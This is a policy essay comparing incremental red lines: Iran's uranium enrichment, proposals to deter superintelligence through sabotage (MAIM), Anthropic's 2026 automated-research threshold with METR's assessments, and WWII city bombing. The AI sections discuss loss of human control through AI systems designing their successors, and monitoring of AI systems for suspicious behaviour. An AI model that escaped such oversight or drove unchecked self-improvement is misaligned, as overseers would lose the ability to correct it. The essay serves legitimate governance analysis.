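Israeli leaders were setting limits for Iran long before it enriched uranium to 60%. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, listed these limits in *Red Lines in the Sand*, published in Foreign Policy in October 2012. In 2004 Ariel Sharon set the point of no return at the technical ability to run an enrichment plant. As Iran approached that point, his defence minister moved the limit to enrichment itself. In 2006, once Iran was enriching, Ehud Olmert moved it to more than a limited number of cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges. Allison concluded that each time Iran crossed a line, Israel retreated to the next one and issued louder warnings, which had no more effect than the earlier ones.

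The American line was further off and less definite. In *The Thin Red Line*, Tandler (2012) described President Obama's limit as the acquisition of a weapon, but Obama had not defined what counted as acquiring one.

In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, tried to set a clear limit on Iran's enrichment. At the United Nations he held up a cartoon of a bomb, drew a red line across it, and said Iran must not accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. Allison expected Iran to reach that amount in about six months. An analysis from the Washington Institute pointed out that the drawing confused viewers, who could not tell whether its "90%" meant progress towards a bomb or a level of enrichment.

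Even so, this line held better than the earlier ones. Iran kept its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20% below the limit, partly by turning some of it into material for reactor fuel, and agreed in November 2013 to dilute or convert the rest. Meanwhile, it installed thousands more centrifuges, which the line did not cover, so the precise limit seems to have restrained little beyond the stock itself.

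### From 3.67% to 60%

The 2015 agreement set a broader limit, allowing Iran to enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep only about 200 kg of it. By Holdren's method, 64% of the work towards a weapon is already done at that level, so the cap on the stock mattered as much as the cap on enrichment. One bomb containing 25 kg of 93% uranium would have needed nearly 700 kg of the permitted material. Together with limits on centrifuges, these caps kept Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb, at about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked that Iran complied.

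President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran started to exceed the limits a year later. The shares of work in the table come from Holdren's method.

| Date | Highest level | Share of work done | Main open response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.67% | 64% | None: the agreement allowed it |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | 69% | Protests, with US sanctions already in force |
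| January 2021 | 20% | 90% | Protests, then talks on reviving the agreement |
| April 2021 | 60% | 97% | Protests and warnings while talks continued |
| June 2025 | 60%, with 440.9 kg in stock | 97% | Israeli and American bombing |

The rise from 20% to 60% added only about seven percentage points of work, although it sounds like the largest step. The rise from 4.5% to 20% added about three times as much, but Iran had also enriched to 20% before the agreement, so that level was less new.

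The United States did not hold to its red lines either. In June 2019, Brewer and Nephew reported in *The new red line on Iran will fail* that the Trump administration considered any cut in the one-year breakout time unacceptable. Two and a half years later, the breakout time was probably about a month, according to Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* (2021). By then the American envoy was warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller observed that every president since George W. Bush had kept a military option open but had not needed to decide what would trigger it, because Iran had been so far from a bomb.

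The response also included physical attacks. Iran blamed Israel for killing its leading nuclear scientist in November 2020 and for an explosion at its Natanz enrichment plant in April 2021. Days after the explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. Sabotage let Israel punish steps that were too small to start a war over, but it also gave Iran a reason to take the next step.

After April 2021 the enrichment percentage stopped rising, but the stock kept growing. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and about 42 kg of 60% uranium contains that much. The agency reported that Iran had 43 kg in May 2022. Iran had thus passed the limit that Netanyahu drew in 2012, and with more highly enriched uranium than he had drawn it for, but no air strikes immediately followed. Netanyahu was out of office then, but he returned that December and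 waited another two and a half years before ordering strikes.

In those years some American analysts again called for a red line. Noronha (2024) wrote in *Blocking the Breakout* that the programme had "crept closer and closer toward breakout" and urged the government to decide what it would enforce. JINSA, a group that favours a hard policy towards Iran, published the paper.

### The strikes of June 2025 and their aftermath

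On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

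After the bombing, it was still unclear what had happened to the uranium. Goldston calculates that the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% could supply nine weapons after further enrichment, and that a single cascade of 175 of Iran's better centrifuges could enrich enough for one weapon every 25 days. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026. In March, Iran's foreign minister said he had offered to dilute the stock, and Goldston thought dilution was well worth bargaining for. By the end of July, JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) described Trump's own framework deal as defunct.

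The IAEA can no longer establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, as EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported in October. In November, Reuters saw a confidential report in which the agency admitted not knowing exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. Six days later, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding access. Holdren believes that Iran has more reason to build a bomb now than before the 2026 attacks.

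### Whether Iran reached a threshold

Salami tactics plausibly explain the long delay before the strikes. According to another Washington Institute analysis, Iran was expanding its capabilities carefully while avoiding full conflict, and an open dash for a weapon would probably draw a devastating response. No single step from 2019 to 2021 seemed worth a war, but together the steps cut the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb from about a year to about a month.

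Iran's behaviour fits the label imperfectly, though, because Iran announced its violations, which a state hoping to escape notice would not do. It presented them as a reversible response to American sanctions, so it wanted a reaction, in the form of sanctions relief. The steps were small enough to avoid war, but announcing them added pressure for that relief.

The strikes suggest that Iran's opponents also had a cumulative threshold. When the bombing started, Iran had not raised its enrichment level for four years, but its stockpile had grown from enough for one bomb in 2022 to enough for about nine. The strikes are hard to explain if people always judge each step against the last one.

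But the last steps were large. The IAEA's quarterly reports put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 182 kg in November 2024, 275 kg in February 2025 and 409 kg in May. Iran had added more in those six months than in the previous three and a half years. The strikes could therefore have been a reaction to the sudden acceleration as much as to the total.

Iran had also become much easier to attack. Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, had deterred Israel with a large arsenal of rockets until Israel killed most of its leaders in the autumn of 2024. Israeli aircraft damaged Iran's air defences that October, and the Syrian government, another ally, fell in December. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and set a deadline for a new agreement, and Israel attacked just after the deadline passed. These changes had made what Maass calls retaliation less risky to carry out against Iran. The same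 stock of uranium might not have led to an attack in 2022, when Hezbollah could still have fired thousands of rockets in response.

The weakening of Iran's defences and allies probably explains the timing of the attack better than any fixed amount of uranium does. The growing stock gave Israel and the United States a stronger reason to attack, and the events of late 2024 made an attack less risky. If so, a cumulative threshold depends on how risky it is to react as well as on how much has changed.

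A formal model by the political scientist James Fearon suggests another reason why tolerance might end just before the last step. If each concession shifts the military balance smoothly, the weaker side keeps conceding and no war occurs. War becomes possible when a small further gain would change the balance abruptly. A finished bomb would have given Iran a nuclear deterrent, which it lacked even with 99% of the work done. Some proposals to deter the development of superintelligence through sabotage similarly assume that a rival's last advance would be decisive.

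### A military reaction without a stigma

The attackers wanted to take a capability away from a particular opponent. They could want this even if nobody thought enriching uranium was shameful, and few people think it is. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium without disgrace. Several governments condemned the bombing, and Iran's engineers did not become outcasts at home.

The bomb itself does draw disapproval. Iran has always denied wanting one, and its officials long cited a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Noronha reports that by 2024 some officials were openly questioning whether the ruling was permanent. Stopping at 60% enrichment let Iran gain most of the capability without building the weapon it publicly condemned. An AI company could do much the same if only superintelligence were taboo and every system just short of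 it were acceptable.

The Iranian case therefore counts against the strongest version of the small-steps argument, that gradual progress never provokes anyone. But it offers little support for the hope that accumulated change will produce a moral reaction, since two governments can decide to use force solely because they judge a program dangerous.

### What Iran's opponents had that critics of AI lack

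Iran's opponents could describe its progress in numbers that everyone accepted, including Iran. They had a written baseline of 3.67% enrichment, and until June 2025 inspectors reported the size of the stockpile every three months. AI has no common measure of how close a system is to superintelligence, no treaty that sets a permitted level, and no international agency with a right to inspect a company's data centres. By its own account, Anthropic could not always tell whether its models had crossed thresholds it had written.

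Those advantages did not bring a quick response. Governments knew exactly how far Iran had moved from the 2015 limits and objected at each stage, so they had neither forgotten the limits nor grown comfortable with the new level. They held back because acting could do them serious harm. This obstacle differs from the fading attention that Volokh described, and better record-keeping would not remove it. It may be a smaller obstacle to stigma than to military action, because condemning a company would harm most people far less than a war would.

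The measurements were also incomplete. The IAEA lost its view of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many machines it may have hidden. The size of the uranium stockpile was also better evidence of Iran's capability than of what it had decided to do. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticised the whole preference for tangible indicators, which can distract governments from what a state is trying to achieve.

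Iran's 20% enrichment figure was accurate but misleading, because it made Iran look less than a quarter of the way to weapons-grade uranium when it had already done nine-tenths of the work. If governments ever agree on a scale for AI, a system with a modest score could be similarly close to the level they fear, particularly if AI can do much of the remaining work itself.

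## Automated AI research as a red line approached by degrees

One proposal would have governments treat each other's most dangerous AI projects much as Israel and the United States treated Iran's enrichment plants. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in advance. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own, looser threshold for automated AI research, which gives some evidence of how such a line works in practice.

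### A threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody could counter, or even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

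A state might threaten to escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and the bombing of data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja think this is feasible because frontier AI needs huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

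A threat like this needs a trigger, and the proposal names an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI assists people. At machine speed, such research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It is also a likely way to lose control of AI, because the systems would design their successors with little human oversight. Even the developer's allies would therefore have reason to object. Hendrycks also gave a practical reason for choosing this trigger in a post quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), saying he expected a recursion to take months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

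### Whether anyone could tell that the line had been crossed

MIRI replied in April 2025 that a state could cross this line gradually, like the child wading in Schelling's story. It argued that a red line deters only if everyone knows where it is, other states can see when someone crosses it, and nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing it. The speed-up that AI gives to researchers "will increase smoothly over time", so no moment clearly counts as the crossing. If AI does 30% of a company's research one year and 40% the next, the company has done nothing on any particular day that would justify an attack. The company need not be trying to automate research, since a model built to be good at programming will also be good at building AI.

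Putting the red line at full automation would reduce disputes over degree, but MIRI thinks that would be dangerously late. The step from permitted work, such as AI writing software by itself, to a decisive advantage might be very short. An earlier line, at the ability to automate research, would be hard to measure. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model more capable with extra training or better tools. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance. It could threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but it would have to tie the threat to a line it could already monitor. MIRI would rather restrict things that are easier to count, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, even if that delayed some of AI's benefits.

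Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that a limit can deter people even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in testing where that threshold lies. Laws also constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a limit can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example, but they think states could start with a rough limit and refine it through continued talks. If the talks failed, a rival would learn from a minor act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

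Hendrycks and Khoja's two examples have advantages that AI research lacks. Everyone can see when a cyberattack has blacked out a city, even if nobody knows how large a blackout would bring retaliation. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court can demand evidence and settle each case. Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections of data centres, which would help, but governments would have to agree to them first.

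Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to adapt to the strategic situation. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect officials to become more watchful and more willing to accept sabotage as they understand the danger. The argument about small steps implies the opposite, that standards follow practice and people come to accept automated research as it spreads. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about officials even if no stigma forms, because a government can attack a programme that few people find shameful, as happened in Iran.

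### Anthropic's threshold and its changing baseline

Anthropic first set a capability threshold for automated AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. It has revised the definition several times since.

The current definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for progress to accelerate dramatically, for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic would look for a doubling in the pace of progress that could plausibly be due largely to automation, and for signs that progress would accelerate even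 more if the trend continued.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. To double that pace, a company would have to achieve the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year.

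Between February and July 2026 Anthropic changed what it would compare the pace with.

| Version | Pace that progress must double |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April | The pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research |
| 3.4, July | Both the April standard and the fastest extended pace Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models |

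Anthropic changed the February wording in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) because readers could take it to mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress, but also replaced a dated period with a pace that nobody can observe.

The July change dealt with the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady, then progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this case because it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

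A threshold defined relative to a recent trend can move as the trend does. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 25% with each generation of models, from 1 to 1.25, 1.56, 1.95 and 2.44. By the fifth generation the pace has more than doubled, but it is only about 1.54 times the average of the previous three generations. That ratio stays the same however long the acceleration continues at this rate. The pace would have to rise by about 45% every generation to reach twice that three-generation average.

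Anthropic's policy avoids the simplest form of this problem by excluding from the baseline any progress to which AI contributed significantly. But AI's contribution also grew gradually, so someone has to decide when it became significant. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its 2025 speed-up. If a speed-up attributed to other factors lasts for three generations of models, the faster pace can become the new baseline, and later progress has to double that pace to reach the threshold. A company could therefore raise its own threshold through an honest mistake about why it had sped up.

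### Judgements from February to September 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed that part of the report and published its criticism in May. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

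METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Its point about acceleration proved more important than the survey errors, because Anthropic later decided that it had met the threshold based on the pace of progress, not the replacement of its researchers.

In April Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had not crossed the threshold, although it took seriously an estimate that the model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined one meaning of that estimate, that AI help was worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast. The essay called this very unlikely, but its author wrote in the full title that he would "radically shorten" his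 timelines for advanced AI if the fourfold gain were real, which gave him a fixed baseline for judging later evidence.

METR tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. On 9 June METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. That conclusion was sensible, but it also shows how small steps can hide a large change, because a model that is on trend can seem unremarkable even when it does things no earlier public model could.

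That month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, though Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also said that it would slow down or pause only if rival frontier companies verifiably did the same.

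In August Anthropic published another risk report, covering models as of 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company now believed AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored so well that the tests no longer registered improvements.

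The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. There the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but readers of the public report could not tell how close the company was to its limit.

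Outside checks were also becoming more dependent on Anthropic. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. By then Claude was leading 26% of research work at Anthropic, a large share but still far from full automation.

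### METR's report of 5 November

METR staff then spent 12 August to 29 October examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

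The estimate came partly from an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The public figures therefore do not establish whether the pace had doubled.

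*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival government would have even more trouble enforcing a red line, unless its spies could obtain better evidence than METR was allowed to publish.

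Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress would require far more than doubling the speed of researchers. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means raising total progress from 9-fold to 81-fold a year. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold increase, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress at the old pace (3 × 3 × 3).

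Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so that

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

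These numbers are rough and depend on METR's uncertain estimate. But if they are even approximately correct, the gain that Redwood Research's essay described in April as very unlikely had arrived by the autumn. They also show why a doubled pace sounds less dramatic than it is, much as Iran's 20% enrichment sounded modest although nine-tenths of the work was done.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

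### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that this had happened before and wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

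On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing again, writing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks, was dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be true. The card assessed one model, whereas the filing covered the company's overall progress, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it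 expects as well as one it observes.

Acting on expectations lets a company respond earlier than it could by waiting for benchmark scores. The scores show how fast the company was working when it built its latest models, so by the time a doubling appears in them, the faster research is already under way. Anthropic did not wait for proof that one of its models had crossed the line, whereas NASA's reasoning before the Challenger disaster required engineers who wanted to stop the launch to prove that it was unsafe.

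But expectations are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish. The public could read that the company had met the threshold but could not see the evidence or tell when it happened.

MIRI's objection fits these events well. METR thought 15 July was a plausible date for the crossing. Cotra judged from METR's November report that it had already occurred, and Anthropic said so four days after her essay, while denying that its newest model had crossed. These were informed people using the same policy, some with unusual access to the company, yet they could not agree on a date. Governments waiting for this threshold before sabotaging a rival would have had no clear moment to act.

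The events are a weaker test of Hendrycks's proposed red line, which he reserved for fully autonomous research by a large fleet of AI systems. Anthropic had not reached that point. His defenders could also say that a vague threshold did some good, since it gave METR something to investigate and forced the company to reach a public conclusion. Those benefits were real, but they came from one company's voluntary policy and its duty to inform investors, and no government had to recognise a violation or risk a war over it.

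### How people and the company responded

AP (2026) reported METR's finding the day it appeared, as news that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The later change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" was less conspicuous. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who missed the amended prospectus could easily not have known that the line had been crossed.

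Researchers disagreed about how surprising the news was. Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, because he had already concluded that AI was speeding up quickly. Each published estimate of the speed-up had made the next one less surprising. He noted that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had estimated at least 1.5 times, and that another card had estimated about 1.7.

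Mowshowitz had expected it, but he was no less worried. He thought the situation looked grim and that progress at this speed would probably kill everyone. His reaction is a counterexample to one part of the argument about small steps, the idea that people start to accept a development once it stops surprising them. He had adjusted his forecasts without changing his view of what would be acceptable. But he follows the subject closely and already held strong views, so he is a poor guide to how most people respond.

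Those who called for government action wanted information first. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed that legislators should see the full METR report and everything else the company knew. Brinsa objected less to the acceleration than to the difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had told METR. Lorica thought the findings made it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI improving itself. Legislators do not yet have the evidence or a definition, so they are far from forbidding anything.

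Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded, so there was no share price to show what investors thought, but the company had presented automated research to them as an opportunity as well as a danger. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the first filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. Companies must disclose risks in a prospectus, but no law required Anthropic to build its plan around automated research. It would probably not have presented this research as the way to win if it had expected investors to find it shameful.

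Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because in February it had dropped its commitment to pause. The current policy instead lists plans for this stage, which include doing ambitious security research, recording all critical development work, and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, well before it met the threshold. In the November filing, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

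Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models twenty days after the determination. This was a substantial change in conduct, and the threshold may have contributed to it. But pausing releases does not by itself stop a company from using its newest models internally, where automated AI research takes place.

Anthropic mostly seems to have interpreted an uncertain measure reasonably. Its estimates were close to two for months, METR's plausible range included values above and below two, and the company declared the threshold met before any single model had met it. People who had simply come to accept automated research would have had little reason to do that. But there were also signs of gradual normalization. The company made the test harder to satisfy in July, shortly before its estimates approached two, and a series of models that each followed the existing trend reached a level its own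 policy had treated as exceptional.

The wider reaction was still forming in early December, less than four weeks after the determination. Early responses suggest alarm among specialists and distrust of the redactions, with little sign that people considered the research itself disgraceful. Anthropic expects the acceleration to continue. If progress reaches three or four times the old pace and people compare it only with the doubled pace of 2026, the threshold will have become the accepted baseline.

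## City bombing and the later stigma on nuclear weapons

We can't yet tell whether people who accept automated AI research now will condemn it later, but the history of bombing includes both acceptance and condemnation. Between 1939 and 1945, governments that had denounced the bombing of civilians moved, mostly in small steps, to doing it on a huge scale. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but within about fifteen years, using a nuclear weapon had become almost unthinkable.

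### From Roosevelt's appeal to the 1942 directive

On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt (1939) asked the governments of Europe to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, which he called "inhuman barbarism". Two weeks later, his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939) recalled that several had replied that they would attack only military targets. By then German bombers had already killed thousands of people in Polish towns. Germany had also announced that it would bombard open towns in Poland, and The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took this as Germany's real answer to the appeal. In December, Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939) asked American manufacturers to remember that their country condemned such attacks.

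Britain had similar rules. In 1938 its prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, listed three principles: deliberate attacks on civilians were illegal, airmen had to be able to identify a military target, and they had to take reasonable care not to hit people nearby. *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, a defence of the Royal Air Force (RAF) by Gray, a retired air commodore, shows that senior officers took these principles seriously but did not expect them to last. The head of the RAF wrote that Britain could not be the first "to take the gloves off".

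The gloves came off over about two years.

1. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The British Cabinet, which was also alarmed by the German advance into France, then let its bombers attack more than purely military targets.
2. In June 1940 new instructions told the RAF to interpret "military" in the broadest sense.
3. In October 1940, after weeks of German raids on London, a directive called for "heavy material destruction in large towns" to show Germans the power of bombing.
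4. In July 1941 a directive named civilian morale as one of Germany's weakest points and ordered attacks on crowded industrial towns on moonless nights.
5. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry authorised bombing "without restriction", aimed mainly at the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers.

*Area bombing*, a documentary history of the campaign, says that before the war the British government would have considered the last of these orders illegal. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the American research organisation RAND, concludes that by 1942 the order merely approved what bomber crews were already doing. The RAF had lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, and at night an average crew could not reliably find a target smaller than a city. Sallagar thinks the change was easier to accept because it was slow. British leaders believed they could stop whenever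 they chose, but by then they could spare civilians only by giving up the bombing of Germany altogether. Gray, who is much more sympathetic to the RAF, agrees that gradual decisions were easier to make than a single large one would have been.

Small steps were only part of the cause. Hitler's assault on London in September 1940 was a deliberate, large escalation, and it made British retaliation look moderate. Roosevelt had also asked each government to refrain from bombing cities only as long as its enemies did, so the first country to break the rule released the others from it. The clauses about competitors in AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness.

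### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

The number of people killed per raid rose greatly during the war, though not every raid killed more than the one before. The figures below are estimates, and those for the two atomic bombs leave out people who died later from burns and radiation.

| Attack | Deaths | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, May 1940 | About 850 | To force a Dutch surrender |
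| Hamburg, July 1943 | About 37,000 | To cripple war industry and its workers' morale |
| Dresden, February 1945 | About 25,000 | To disrupt German movements behind the eastern front |
| Tokyo, March 1945 | 80,000–100,000 | To destroy industry spread among houses |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | 70,000–80,000 | To force a Japanese surrender |
| Nagasaki, August 1945 | 35,000–40,000 | The same |

British officials acted as if the public had not come to accept all this. In 1943 ministers repeatedly told Parliament that the RAF still aimed only at targets of military importance. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wanted the government to admit that it was destroying cities on purpose. The Air Ministry's top civil servant replied that the ministry preferred to "provoke the minimum of public controversy" and avoid a conflict with religious and humanitarian opinion. The officials had apparently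 come to accept more than they thought the public had.

The attack on Dresden supports this reading. It killed fewer people than the attack on Hamburg but caused a stronger moral reaction, largely because of how a news agency described it. After a briefing at Allied headquarters in Paris, the Associated Press reported that Allied air chiefs had decided on "deliberate terror bombing" of German cities. Many American newspapers printed the story. British censors soon suppressed it, but a member of Parliament, Richard Stokes, read it aloud in the House of Commons on 6 March. Winston Churchill, who had pressed for attacks on cities in eastern Germany, then wrote a memo questioning bombing "simply for the sake of increasing terror, though under other pretexts". He withdrew it when the RAF's leaders protested.

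People reacted to the bombing of Dresden when somebody gave a familiar practice a name that made it sound like a crime. The argument that small steps prevent a stigma leaves out this possibility, because it rests on the premise that only an unusually large step can look like a transgression. But the reaction was mild and came when the war was nearly won, so people risked little by condemning the bombing.

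It also did nothing to protect Japan. Four days after Stokes spoke, and less than six years after Roosevelt's appeal, 325 American bombers flew low over Tokyo and dropped clusters of napalm bombs. Their commander, Curtis LeMay, later said of war that "when you've killed enough they stop fighting" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Before Hiroshima, the Firebombs Were Worse*).

Some historians reject the idea that the Americans gradually came to accept bombing cities. Chrimicles argues in *The Paradox of Precision* that they remained committed to precision bombing throughout the war. That fairly describes what many American airmen believed about their campaign in Europe, but it is hard to reconcile with the firebombing of Tokyo. If Chrimicles is right, the Americans kept their standard but stopped applying it to Japan, where racism made the exception easier.

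### Hiroshima as one more step

By August 1945, most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient way to bomb cities, which they were already doing. Tannenwald calls the atomic bombing "a more or less seamless continuation" of the earlier bombing, and an air force study that October described the bomb as simply an additional weapon. The historian Tami Biddle, quoted in *Day 34 Book Excerpt American Arsenal* (2015), writes that over Hiroshima "no moral threshold was crossed" that the Americans had not crossed earlier that year. American bombers had already destroyed 67 Japanese cities, according to *Bombers Over Japan* (2013), a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

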